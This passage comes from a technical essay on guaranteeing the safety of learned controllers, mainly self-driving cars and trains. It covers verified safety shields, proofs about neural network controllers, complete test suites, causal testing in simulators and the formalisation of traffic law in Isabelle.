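| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

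Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. Without a shield, the aircraft still crashed 25 times on average during 10,000 test steps. The fixed shield cut the score by a third or more on the train and aircraft tasks, and the robot using it never learned to cross the river. The adaptive shield recovered most of the loss. Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time in training. But the simulators followed the equations in the shield's model, so the absence of crashes is evidence that the software works, but not that real trains follow those equations.

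The failure budget was 10⁻⁷ per run in every task but the first. A fleet that made a million trips a day on that budget could average one failure every ten days and still meet its guarantee.

This method is the closest of these to what Mainzer proposed. The equations of motion are a causal model, since they predict what happens when the controller sets the acceleration. People wrote the form of the equations from physics, the shield learns the unknown numbers from data, and a prover checks the rule. The learner's commands serve as interventions, which avoids much of the difficulty of learning causes from passive recordings. Discovering the form of the equations from data would be much harder to combine with a proof.

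The method also needs some limit on how the unknowns change. For a track with unknown slopes, Feng and colleagues assume a maximum rate at which the slope's effect can vary along it. This is reasonable for railways, which engineers build with gentle gradients, but road friction can change abruptly at the edge of a puddle.

### Checking the network before it drives

A monitor has to run for as long as the system does, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to use the same proof to check a network in advance. For the braking car, this would mean proving that, at every distance and speed satisfying v² ≤ 2bd, the network accelerates only if the braking rule holds. If that is proved, the car is safe without a monitor on a journey of any length.

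This reduces the safety of the whole car to a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. Most network verifiers can't check that condition directly, because they accept only linear conditions and the rule contains v². Teuber and colleagues enclose the curved conditions between straight lines, check the resulting linear conditions with an existing verifier, and test any counterexample against the exact formula.

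One test used a network with 270 ReLUs that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. An earlier proof in differential dynamic logic had established which advice is safe. The test covered eight cases, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already be following. When the other aircraft flew level, the network was safe in two cases and unsafe in six. The unsafe cases each contained between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of dangerous inputs. In one example, the network tells a climbing pilot to descend, which brings the aircraft dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, even the two safe cases had counterexamples.

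Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could fail in unlikely gusts. They discovered this only through verification.

These networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers that other verifiers handle, but the proof has to cover the controller's entire range of inputs instead of small changes to one image.

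Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a simulated motorway, where a network drives behind another car in a single lane. The rule has to allow for the car in front braking as hard as it can. Before they could verify anything, they found that the simulator did not match its written description. The network's "brake" action only lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s.

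They therefore trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly. The verifier ran for 3.6 hours and found the network unsafe, and the unsafe cases led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting. An improved version had 4,852 crashes. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show which network is safer, but neither was fit to drive without a monitor.

In early experiments, the simulator departed from the equations so often that the model monitor's alarm would have disabled the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was still inside the invariant.

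On a wet road, this relaxed check would always raise the alarm too late. In the earlier example, it does so when v² exceeds 2 × 5 × d, and by then a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs at least a quarter more road than it has. A strict model monitor could detect the weak braking the first time the car braked, perhaps with hundreds of metres to spare. But engineers can't use a strict monitor if it constantly raises false alarms, so they have to make the model more accurate or allow for larger errors.

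### Caution, sensors and missing physics

Allowing for larger errors makes the car drive more cautiously. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s² but the rear car can rely on only 5 m/s². With a half-second cycle, the rule that Prebet and colleagues proved requires a gap of about 49 m before the rear car may even coast. If rain might reduce the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap grows to about 71 m. That combination is unlikely, but a worst-case proof has to include it. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the rear car would have to drop back each time.

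Existing research gives little basis for judging how much caution is acceptable. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a 2022 survey, found only "first traces of a standard benchmark set" in the field. It also found that the usual measures, such as a monitor's computing time, were unsuitable for methods that are bound to be overcautious.

Every monitor also depends on its sensors. The 2018 theorem assumes that the learner can observe the state of the world directly. If a camera system overestimates distances by 10%, an obstacle 50 m away appears to be at 55 m. The monitor then lets the car accelerate, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.6 m/s even on a dry road. Engineers can add a margin if they know the largest possible error, but no margin helps if the camera system misses a pedestrian altogether. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020)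 therefore calls for safety specifications for vision systems, which nobody knows how to write in general.

*Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) gives the example of inferring from a dry road that it isn't raining. Logic can guarantee that inference, Platzer writes, but recognising a dry road in an image is a task for a neural network. The braking rule therefore relies on the same kind of learned component that the monitor was supposed to make harmless.

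The rule also covers only the situations in its model. The motorway proof involves just one other car. If that car is ahead, the safe fallback is to brake, and if it is behind, to accelerate. With a stopped car in front and a lorry close behind, the two fallbacks conflict and neither proof applies.

The equations for braking have been known for centuries, but no equation predicts where a child on the pavement will run. A modeller can assume that the child might run in any direction at up to some maximum speed, but the resulting rule would slow the car to a crawl beside every busy pavement. There are also no equations of motion from which to derive a safe diagnosis for a network that reads tissue scans. The rule that a car must wait behind a stopped school bus, even when the next lane is clear, has to come from traffic law because it can't be derived from mechanics.

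## Testing against a model

The braking rule protects a car only if its brakes, sensors and software behave as the proof assumes, and checking this requires running the car. Most testers pick whatever examples seem worth trying. In model-based testing, they derive the examples from an explicit model of the required behaviour, and for simple machines this can establish as much as a proof. It works much less well for neural networks, so engineers test those with weaker methods and reserve the strong ones for the software around them.

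### What the model supplies

A model helps a tester choose inputs, work out the right outputs and judge when she has tested enough. For example, the timing module of Mainzer's network switch should behave like a machine with the states Start, Wait and Route. Any path through that machine gives her a sequence of inputs and the outputs to expect. The machine has twelve transitions, one for each state and combination of the two input signals, so she can track her progress by counting how many she has tried.

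She then needs a definition of conformance, meaning agreement between a system and its model. A standard one is the ioco relation (for "input-output conformance") of Jan Tretmans, a computer scientist at Radboud University Nijmegen. In lecture slides, Tretmans (2014) writes it as

i ioco s ⇔ for every σ in Straces(s): out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

Here i is the implementation, s is the specification, and σ is any sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification allows. The set out(i after σ) contains everything the implementation might output next. The implementation conforms if, after every such sequence, it can output only what the specification allows. Silence counts as an output, because otherwise an implementation that never produced any output would always conform.

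Suppose the specification of a drinks machine allows coffee or tea after a 20-cent coin. A machine that always serves coffee conforms, but one that sometimes serves soup does not, nor does one that takes the coin and does nothing. If the specification leaves out 50-cent coins, the machine can do anything when it gets one and still conform. Similarly, a car that drives into floodwater conforms to a specification that leaves out floods.

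The theory also assumes that the real system behaves like some machine of the same general kind as the model, which *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) calls the testing hypothesis. Even under this assumption, it isn't obvious how many passed tests, if any number, would prove conformance, although a single failure disproves it. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (Simao and Petrenko, 2014) notes that the usual ways of generating tests for ioco may need an unbounded number of tests to form a complete suite, meaning one that is certain to catch every fault.

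### When passing every test is a proof

A finite test suite can be complete if the tester knows the largest number of states the implementation could have. T. S. Chow published a way to build one, the W-method, in 1978. The method assumes that the specification has n states, the implementation has at most m, neither behaves randomly, and the tester can always reset the system to its starting state.

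1. For each state in the specification, she finds a short input sequence that leads there from the start.
2. From each of these states, she applies every possible sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs.
3. After each sequence, she applies further inputs whose outputs tell the states apart, to check where the system has ended up.

The timing module has four possible inputs at each tick. A new frame of data may start while no port is active (F) or while one is (F′). If no frame starts, a port may be active (A) or everything may be idle (I). Applying A twice is enough to tell the three states apart:

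| State | Inputs that lead there | Correct outputs for A, A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0, 0 |
| Wait | F | 0, 1 |
| Route | F, A | 1, 0 |

If the circuit has at most three states, m − n + 1 is 1, and the tester tries each of the four inputs in each state. This gives twelve sequences, but two of them are the beginnings of longer ones, so ten tests are enough. A faulty circuit might go from Route back to Wait after an idle tick, instead of to Start, and could then trigger arbitration twice for one frame. The test F, A, I, A, A exposes this fault, because the last two outputs should be 0, 0 but are 0, 1.

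Suppose a different faulty circuit stops waiting after two idle ticks. It has a fourth state, in which it has already waited for one tick. It passes all ten tests because none of them has two idle ticks in a row. If the tester allows for four states, she must apply every pair of inputs from each specified state, and the test F, I, I, A, A catches the fault.

The larger suite has 40 tests and takes 204 ticks. The real module stores its state in two one-bit registers, so it can't have more than four states, regardless of how it is wired. A circuit that passes the 40 tests will therefore give the right output for every input stream, however long. Mainzer ranks model-based testing below theorem proving, but here both establish the same result, although the proof assumes that the description of the circuit is accurate and the tests assume only that the circuit has no more than four states.

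The method works because the tests reveal at least n different states in any system that passes them, so at most m − n remain hidden. Any hidden state the system can reach is at most m − n inputs away from a known one, and each transition out of it takes one more input to test.

Allowing for hidden states soon becomes expensive. With p possible inputs, there are n states to start from, p^(m−n+1) longest input sequences from each, and fewer than n sequences for telling the states apart. The suite therefore needs at most n² · p^(m−n+1) tests. For a specification with ten states and four inputs, this gives:

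| Extra states allowed for | Maximum number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 25,600 |
| 5 | 409,600 |
| 10 | 419,430,400 |

### Why neural networks strain the method

An image classifier without memory has only one state, but a complete test suite would have to include every possible picture. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so p is about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Memory makes the suite even larger, because the number of states is in the formula's exponent. For a network of 300 on/off neurons that feeds its outputs back in, the only safe upper limit on the number of states is 2³⁰⁰.

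The tester also lacks exact expected outputs, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. For example, nobody can give the one correct steering angle for a bend, and several may be fine.

A car's inputs depend on its earlier outputs, since steering changes what the camera sees next. The tester has to model the road, the weather and other drivers as well as the car. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing a network only on recorded data misses failures that build up from many small errors. Testers therefore connect the whole driving system to a simulator and use a scenario model to describe what may vary, such as the road type, weather and traffic.

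The scenario model supplies test inputs and a measure of coverage, but full coverage is impractical. Ten features with five values each have about 9.8 million combinations. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that drives in the simulator CARLA took about 13 minutes each. At that rate, one computer would need about 240 years to try every combination once. Each combination would also need more than one run, because CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even when the settings are the same.

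Giamattei and colleagues' tool, CART, uses causal learning to decide which drives to run. It learns a causal graph from earlier runs, which includes effects such as how target speed changes the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Road type affects both, so CART adjusts for it as a confounder. CART then runs only the drives that its causal model predicts are most likely to break a safety requirement. In its developers' tests on the Pylot driving system, CART found more violations than leading search methods, and did so more efficiently.

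This is a sensible use for a learned graph because the simulator checks whether the car broke a rule, so a false arrow mostly wastes simulator time. But a missing arrow could direct the tests away from a real danger, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the car is safe.

### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing is useful when a tester doesn't know the right output but does know how two outputs should be related. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), the tester can run the program on x and on π − x and check that the answers agree.

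For a driving network, a tester might require that moving an obstacle closer never makes the car brake less, or that light rain barely changes its steering. Such tests need no labels, so she can generate thousands from one recording. She can also test changes well beyond the tiny pixel changes that most network proofs cover.

However, a faulty program can pass these tests. A program that always returns 0 passes the sine test, and a network that never detects a pedestrian gives consistent answers in sun and rain. The relation can also be wrong. A test may require the steering to be mirrored when the picture is, but the car in the mirrored picture is on the wrong side of the road and may be right to behave differently.

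### Complete tests around the network

Railway engineers have gone furthest in separating the network from software that they can test completely. A train's speed monitor, for instance, might have to do nothing up to 100 km/h, warn the driver between 100 and 105 km/h, and brake above that. Its input is a number rather than one of a few signals, so the W-method does not apply directly. Jan Peleska and colleagues at the University of Bremen developed complete tests for controllers of this kind, including a speed monitor in the European Train Control System. They divide the inputs into classes, so that the model behaves the same way for every input in a class, and test representatives of each class. The guarantee then also assumes that the real software makes no finer distinctions than the tester has allowed for, because the tests could miss a bug that appeared only at 103.7 km/h.

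In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* ("Test methods for AI-based components in railway operation"), Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) describe a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, with Hitachi Rail among the partners. One case study was a network that looks for obstacles on the track. They concluded that nobody can state mathematically what correct obstacle detection is, so they built a formal model of everything around the network, including the decision to brake, and treated the network as a black box that returns a value. For the network itself, they used ordinary tests and robustness tests.

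The model covers trains shunting among points, signals and obstacles. The team simulated it to generate test scenarios, which they could run with either a real neural network or a simulated one that made mistakes. They warn that the interaction between the neural network and the conventional software may be more complex than it looks, for example where the software expects a platform.

Complete tests of the outer software can show that the train brakes whenever the network reports an obstacle, but not that the network reports every obstacle. Writing the model can itself uncover errors before anyone runs a test. In an earlier project, Leuschel's group and the company Thales found more than 40 errors in a new specification for European train control by modelling it.

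### Causal testing

If a system behaves randomly, a metamorphic tester has to run it many times under each setting and compare the averages. Clark and colleagues developed causal testing to make the same comparison using existing runs.

1. The tester draws a causal graph of how the inputs and outputs should be related. Where there is no arrow, one variable must not affect the other.
2. She chooses an input and an output and states the effect she expects, such as an increase or no change.
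3. A program uses the graph to find the confounders, adjusts for them and estimates the effect from the existing runs.
4. The test fails if the estimate, with its margin of error, does not fit the expected effect.

This joins two parts of Mainzer's proposal, causal models and model-based testing, but people draw the graph instead of learning it from data. Foster and colleagues explain that a graph learned from a system's runs describes what the system does, including its bugs. If a bug made a car drive worse when painted a certain colour, the learned graph would contain an arrow from colour to crashes, and the car would pass a test against that graph.

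Drawing the graph is easier than specifying a full state machine, because the graph leaves out how, and how strongly, one variable affects another. It is also easier than drawing a causal graph in most sciences, because the tester sets the inputs before each run, so outputs cannot cause inputs, and inputs usually don't cause each other.

The largest case study is Covasim, a simulator of COVID-19 epidemics that several governments have used to set policy. Clark and colleagues wanted to know how many more infections it would predict in each of 156 places if the virus became more transmissible. Ordinary metamorphic testing took 9,360 runs, 30 for each place at each of two levels of transmissibility. At one to two minutes a run, that is 156 to 312 hours on one computer.

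For the causal test, they used 4,680 runs in which each place had mostly one variant of the virus, which confounded place with transmissibility. They adjusted for people's susceptibility and their contacts at home, school and work. The estimates had a typical error of 5.5%, compared with 20% for a simple regression that ignored the graph and 51.5% for one that estimated each place separately. About 200 of the runs were enough to reduce the error to about 6%.

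The saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because Clark and colleagues also used controlled runs to choose the form of their regression. They first varied the simulator's settings one at a time and watched the results. An epidemiologist might have been able to skip this step by already knowing the right form, but a tester of new software often would not know it.

In another test of Covasim, this time with new runs, the researchers checked the effect of prioritising elderly people for vaccination. The number of people vaccinated should have fallen, but it rose by 483,506 in a simulated population of only 50,000. Covasim's own tests, which exercised 88% of its code, had not detected the bug. The developers fixed it in the next version.

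A failed test can also mean that the tester's expectation was wrong. Clark and colleagues tested a program that draws random lines across a window. An earlier study had claimed that doubling the density of lines should produce four times as many polygons per unit area, but in small windows the factor was closer to three, apparently because lines are less likely to cross a small window. Causal testing found the discrepancy with a fifth as many runs as the ordinary method. Its estimates were rough, however, and for two of the four doublings the estimated factor was lower than all ten direct measurements.

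### Causal tests of driving systems

Foster and colleagues applied the method to four driving programs in CARLA. Two were trained networks that drove using camera images and other sensor data. The other two were "privileged" programs, which received the exact positions of everything around them from the simulator.

One requirement was that the type of car should not affect how many traffic offences a program commits. When the researchers replaced the usual Lincoln saloon with a BMW Isetta, a tiny car from the 1950s, both trained networks drove worse, even though the routes were in their training data. Their average score fell by about 0.11 on a scale where a clean drive scores 1 and each offence takes off 0.3 to 0.5. That is equivalent to an extra offence in 22 to 37 of every 100 drives.

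Foster and colleagues then repeated the analysis with half the data, in which no route had been driven by both cars. The estimates changed only from −0.111 to −0.115 for one network and from −0.112 to −0.102 for the other. One of the privileged programs unexpectedly did slightly better in the Isetta because of a flaw in the scenarios. They sometimes started the car in a position that already counted as an offence, such as just in front of a red light, and this happened less often with the smaller Isetta.

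These results show that testers can reuse ordinary driving data, but they barely test causal adjustment, because nothing confounded the choice of car. Another test, of whether a newer version of CARLA ran more slowly, did have confounders. The numbers of pedestrians and vehicles affected both the length of a drive and the computing time, and the software did not record them. The researchers therefore used the length of the route as an instrumental variable, one that affects the outcome only through the cause of interest, and correctly found the new version slower. Yet ignoring the confounders gave more accurate estimates, with a median error of 0.001 seconds of computing time per simulated second, compared with 0.31 using the instrumental variable.

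The graph was more useful for checking the simulator's scoring. It showed that time spent outside the lane changes how the completed share of a route affects the score. Two tests that did not allow for this failed, although the scoring was correct. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the requirements and drew the graph themselves, which may have favoured the method.

Later work uses causal testing to diagnose failures. When a randomly generated test makes a machine fail, most of the test's steps may be irrelevant. Foster, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) estimate which steps caused the failure, so engineers need fewer repeat runs to identify them. On an artificial pancreas and a water treatment plant, their method typically removed more than half of the irrelevant steps and saved up to 18 hours and $6,300 per test case. Engineers could use the same method to find which part of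 a long drive led a car to pass a school bus.

### Testing what a proof assumes

Tretmans, in *Principles of Model-Based Testing*, defines testing as an activity done by running the product. A test can therefore expose effects that the designers left out of their model, which a proof about that model cannot do. For a car with a proved braking rule, the most useful tests check the assumptions behind the rule. The brakes must deliver the deceleration b, the car must never accelerate harder than A, the controller must decide at least once every ε seconds, and the sensors must not overestimate the distance to an obstacle.

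Each of these is much easier to test than the claim that the car never crashes, because a single stop on a wet track can reveal weak brakes without an accident. But the proof requires the brakes to work every time. If a car made 59 stops on wet roads and always braked at 4 m/s² or more, the tester could be 95% confident only that at least 95% of such stops would meet that rate. To come closer to what the proof requires, she would need many more stops, or a value of b well below anything she had measured.

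Simple tests can also catch mismatches between the proof and the software. In Prebet and colleagues' simulator, for example, a single test of the "brake" command well below the target speed would have shown the car speeding up. A tester can check the monitor with values on either side of its limit. At 20 m/s the rule requires 54.35 m, so the monitor should forbid acceleration at 54.3 m and allow it at 54.4 m. If the sensor reported feet while the monitor expected metres, the car would fail this test even though the proof would still be valid.

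The proof is still necessary because no number of such tests could show that the rule itself is safe at every speed and distance. Engineers only have to prove the rule once, but they have to keep repeating the tests throughout the car's life because brakes wear and tyres age.

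## From recorded driving to a proof of lawful behaviour

Mainzer's slides contain one concrete design for joining causal learning with proof, a diagram about a self-driving car. It has four steps:

1. A recorder logs the car's driving.
2. Causal learning turns the log into a causal model, written as formulas f₁, …, fₖ.
3. People translate the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a widely ratified treaty, into formulas φ₁, …, φₙ.
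4. A proof assistant checks that f₁, …, fₖ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

The sign ⊨ means that the traffic rules hold in every case the model allows. If the check succeeds, a car that behaves as the model describes never breaks those rules. This result applies to the real car and the actual law only if the log and the causal learning produced an accurate model and people translated the law into formulas correctly.

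### Checking the recording directly

The legal part of the design already existed in 2015. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, translated five of the Convention's rules for motorways into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle. They worked at the same university as Mainzer, but their scheme has no causal learning. It checks the recording itself:

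ρ, E ⊨ Φ₁ ∧ … ∧ Φ₅

Here ρ is the recorded behaviour and E is the surroundings. Mainzer's formula has almost the same form but uses a learned model in place of the recording, so he may have adapted theirs.

The recorder must supply the position, direction, speed and acceleration of the car and other road users, the lanes they occupy, and the state of the brake lights. The checker also needs a map with lanes, road edges and speed limits. A recording covers infinitely many instants but consists of a finite list of events, such as a stretch of steady braking or a light coming on, so the checker works through the events one at a time. For the brake-light rule, Rizaldi and Althoff proved that this procedure accepts a recording exactly when the recording satisfies the formal rule.

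They argue that a car that provably always obeys the rules cannot be responsible for a collision. But the argument depends on a complete and accurate log, and most of the data about other road users would come from the car's own sensors. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, it won't be in the log, and the checker may approve a drive that nearly killed the rider.

### One rule in full

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, took on the German rules for overtaking two years later, with legal scholars on the team. One rule says that a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following in that lane. They first wrote its structure in temporal logic, which describes how truths change over time:

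G (begin-overtaking → sd-rear)

G means "at every moment". The formula means that whenever the car is moving into the left lane to overtake, it keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind.

They then defined both terms by measurable quantities. The move begins when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when the whole car is in the left lane. For the safe distance, they followed German court decisions and legal commentaries. The driver behind may have to slow down, but must be able to stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the car behind travels at speed v and starts braking r seconds after the car in front, which was travelling at speed w. If both can brake at b, the rule requires

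gap > vr + v²/(2b) − w²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the rear car has the better brakes, this condition may not be enough, because the cars could touch while both are still moving, even though the rear car would have stopped short of the front car's final position. The checker uses another formula in such cases. Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the checker approves a gap exactly when the cars, braking in this way, would not collide.

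The rules were tried on one simulated drive, produced by an existing motion planner. The overtaking car and the car behind it in the left lane both start at 16.7 m/s, with a gap of 20.2 m. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is one second. At equal speeds the braking distances cancel, so the rule requires only the 16.7 m travelled during the reaction time, and the overtaking car may pull out. If the car behind were doing 20 m/s, the rule would require 27.6 m and forbid the move.

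Isabelle generated the checking program from the verified definitions, but for this test the program used rounded numbers instead of the real numbers in the proof. This leaves the same gap between proof and program that affects proofs about neural networks.

The definition of overtaking has a more serious gap. As Rizaldi and colleagues describe it, the checker detects overtaking only if the car later returns to its original lane. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a car that pulls out, causes a crash and never returns.

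### What happens to vague words

German law also requires an overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues took this to mean the moment the gap to the overtaken car becomes safe. The planner broke this rule by returning too late.

The formal rule gives an odd result with the paper's own figures. The overtaken car is travelling at 11.1 m/s and needs 18.8 m to react and stop. A car pulling in ahead of it at 16.7 m/s needs 17.4 m to stop, so the formula requires a gap of only 1.4 m. At constant speed, the overtaking car would have had to start moving back after about 4.5 seconds, almost touching the other car's bumper. The planner waited until 7.3 seconds, when the gap would have been about 17 m, which most drivers would consider better driving.

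Rizaldi and colleagues also tried a weaker rule, under which the car may return only when the gap is safe. The planner satisfied this rule, but so would a car that never returned from the left lane. They suggest a logic that can express time limits, so that the rule could require the car to return within a few seconds. Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues later used this kind of temporal logic for German motorway rules (2020) and for intersections (2022).

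Other phrases lost more of their meaning. These are three of the rules that Rizaldi and Althoff took from the Vienna Convention:

| Rule in words | Formal version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid damage to the road and other road users | The car's outline never overlaps a road edge or another vehicle | A stationary car breaks the rule when someone drives into it |
| Adapt speed to the road, weather and traffic | Stay below the posted limit | Fog makes no difference |
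| Brake only for safety reasons, and show it with brake lights | The brake lights are on whenever the car is slowing down | Braking for no reason is lawful, but coasting without brake lights is not |

Rizaldi and Althoff acknowledge that visibility is hard to define and that "safety reasons" is very abstract, and they suggest defining the latter by predicting where other vehicles could go. Likewise, somebody has to replace words such as "reasonable" and "necessary" with measurable conditions or leave them out, whereas a court can decide what was reasonable after hearing what happened.

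Even a clear rule can be formalised incorrectly. Drivers must keep right unless they are overtaking or driving a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance. The formula printed in the 2015 paper exempts only a vehicle that meets both conditions, so an ordinary car could never lawfully overtake. The explanation below the formula is correct, so this is probably a slip. Isabelle cannot detect this kind of error because the wrong formula is also well-formed.

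### From the recording to a causal model

Checking a log shows only whether the car obeyed the rules on the recorded drives. Mainzer wants a causal model so that the proof also covers unrecorded drives. Learning this model requires the usual assumptions of causal discovery, such as no hidden confounders. The model's formulas must also use quantities that appear in the formalised law.

Suppose the log shows how a car follows others on a motorway, and causal learning produces this assignment for the gap G in metres:

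G := 2v + N

Here v is the speed in metres per second and N is variation that the model does not explain. When both cars have the same speed and brakes, and the reaction time is one second, the safe-distance rule requires a gap of more than v metres. Whether the model implies the rule depends on N. If N is Gaussian, it can take any value, so the model allows gaps that are too short, even if rarely, and does not imply the rule. If N always stays between −5 and 5, the gap is at least 2v − 5, which is more than v at any speed above 5 m/s. A proof assistant could confirm this in a few lines. But the limit of 5 m is based only on the log containing no larger deviation so far.

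Some rules, such as the formal ban on collisions, cannot be proved from any model of the car alone, because another driver can always run into the car. To prove that the car never collides, engineers would need to add assumptions about everyone else on the road, for instance that they obey the law too.

Some discovery methods represent each assignment in the model by a neural network. Proving properties of such a model in a proof assistant raises the same difficulties as verifying the car's own network.

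### What the proof leaves open

The main weakness of the design is that the proof is about the learned model and not about the car. Call it a mismatch when the car does something on a drive that the model rules out, and let δ be an upper limit on the probability of this. If the model implies the traffic rules, the car can break a rule only on a drive with a mismatch. Therefore

P(the car breaks a rule) ≤ P(mismatch) ≤ δ

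So the proof leaves a risk of up to δ, and we can learn how small δ is only from data. Suppose the car's software accepts a gap of half a second after another car cuts in, but nobody cut in during the recorded drives. The assignment G := 2v + N then fits the whole log and the proof is valid, but the car breaks the law the first time somebody cuts in.

By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3 million drives without a mismatch to be 95% confident that δ is below one in a million. They would also have to assume that future drives resemble the recorded ones.

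The same drives would give the same assurance without a causal model. A drive with no mismatch contains no violation, so checking the 3 million logs directly against the law, as Rizaldi and Althoff propose, would give the same limit on the rate of violations. If a few drives contained harmless mismatches, the direct check would give a lower limit. The causal model adds assurance only if it stays accurate in conditions that the logs do not cover. That is possible, but the tests of causal predictors on new populations give little reason to rely on it.

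Enforcing the same rule with a runtime monitor is often better. The monitor can stop the car from getting too close to the one ahead, even after another car cuts in.

### Guarantees that are statistical from the start

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, accept that the guarantee has to be statistical. They consider a deterministic guarantee, one that rules out every failure, infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They aim for statements of the form

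P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − α

Here err is the error rate, ε is the highest rate the engineers will accept, and α is the chance that the data are misleading.

The method has two steps. Engineers analyse and test the whole system, doing much of this work in simulation, and they also analyse the learned component by itself. They need both because a component's mistakes matter only when they affect the whole system. For example, a car that mistakes a van for a lorry may still brake correctly.

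The authors doubt that a neural network alone can ever be free of serious failures, so they pair it with a monitor. The monitor is built from past decisions:

1. Engineers record the network's internal features for each decision and group similar ones together.
2. They draw a box around each group and mark it as good or bad, depending on whether the decisions in it were right.
3. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the network's decision if the features fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one.

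The guarantee then depends on estimates of how often decisions in a given box are wrong and how reliably the monitor can place future inputs in its boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining these two estimates to future work, so the method does not yet provide the guarantee.

The amount of data needed is also a problem. Suppose a box contains 1,000 independent recorded decisions, all correct. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the proposed tools, puts the error rate in that box below 4.8% with 99% confidence. The formula for failure-free trials gives a tighter bound of 0.46%. Either figure is far too high for a decision that a car makes many times a minute, if a single error can cause a crash.

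Bensalem and colleagues also consider whether failures occur together. If the camera's failures are independent of other failures, its average error rate is enough for the calculation. But fog may hide a pedestrian on the same morning that the road is wet. The analysis then has to estimate the camera's reliability for the particular input, since an average over all weather would understate the risk. A causal model could help here by showing that fog and wet roads share a cause.

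### Explaining an accident

The design is more useful after an accident, when investigators need a model that is accurate for one recorded event. They can test the model by replaying the log through the car's software.

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway and the self-driving car behind hits it. Both were travelling at 30 m/s and braked at 8 m/s². The log shows a gap of 28 m, but the safe-distance rule with a one-second reaction time requires more than 30 m. It also shows that the self-driving car took 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of its usual 0.5, because its camera system briefly lost sight of the car ahead.

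An investigator finds out which fault mattered by changing one quantity in the causal model, keeping the others as recorded and recalculating. If the vehicle ahead has the same speed and brakes, the car needs a gap equal to its speed times its reaction time.

- **With a lawful gap of just over 30 m,** the car would still have crashed, because it needed 45 m. The impact would have come about a sixth of a second later, at the same relative speed of 12 m/s.
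- **With its usual reaction time,** it would have needed only 15 m and would have stopped safely.

The delay in the camera system therefore caused the crash, and the unlawful gap made almost no difference. A check against the traffic rules alone would have found only the gap. Here people can write the equations from physics and take the numbers from the log. Causal learning might then help explain why the camera system lost the car.

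The answer also depends on the words that the formal rules leave out. A car might brake hard on a clear motorway because its camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and a lorry might then run into it. If the car is in the right lane, below the speed limit and showing its brake lights, it may break only one of Rizaldi and Althoff's formal rules, the ban on collisions, which the lorry breaks too. The car's real fault is braking without a safety reason, the part of the braking rule that Rizaldi and Althoff did not formalise.

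Even when the causal account is correct, a court might hold the manufacturer, the camera supplier or the operator liable for the same delay, depending on what each knew and had promised.

### Certifying without a causal account

In *Certifiable AI* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe agrees with Mainzer that statistical learning needs logic, but denies that anyone can give a causal account of a deep network. He defines explaining a system as understanding causally how it gets from an input to an output. People can understand only models with a few variables, but a large network has billions of interacting terms. He argues that explainable AI offers only interpretations, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, which give users a subjective sense of understanding.

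In one sense a network already has an exact causal model, since its equations define how each unit depends on others, and researchers can intervene on any unit and compute the result. But it lacks a model small enough for a person to follow. Landgrebe's argument is strong against a complete model of that size, but partial ones exist. For example, researchers have traced the steps from Dallas through Texas to Austin in a language model. His argument also doesn't rule out Mainzer's design, which could use a simple model of how the car behaves without describing how its network works inside.

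Landgrebe's alternative is to build a system as a chain of steps and end it with logic. His example is a customer-service program for an electricity company:

1. Earlier steps, which may include learned models, translate a customer's message into logical formulas.
2. A theorem prover compares these with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in the field. The ontology lists synonyms, so "annulment" and "withdrawal" both count as revoking a contract.
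3. A rules engine carries out the request. If the prover finds no match, it passes the message to a person.

The last two steps always give the same result for the same formulas, so engineers can specify and test them. Landgrebe wants regulators to certify such systems as they certify aircraft. This certification would not be a proof about the whole system.

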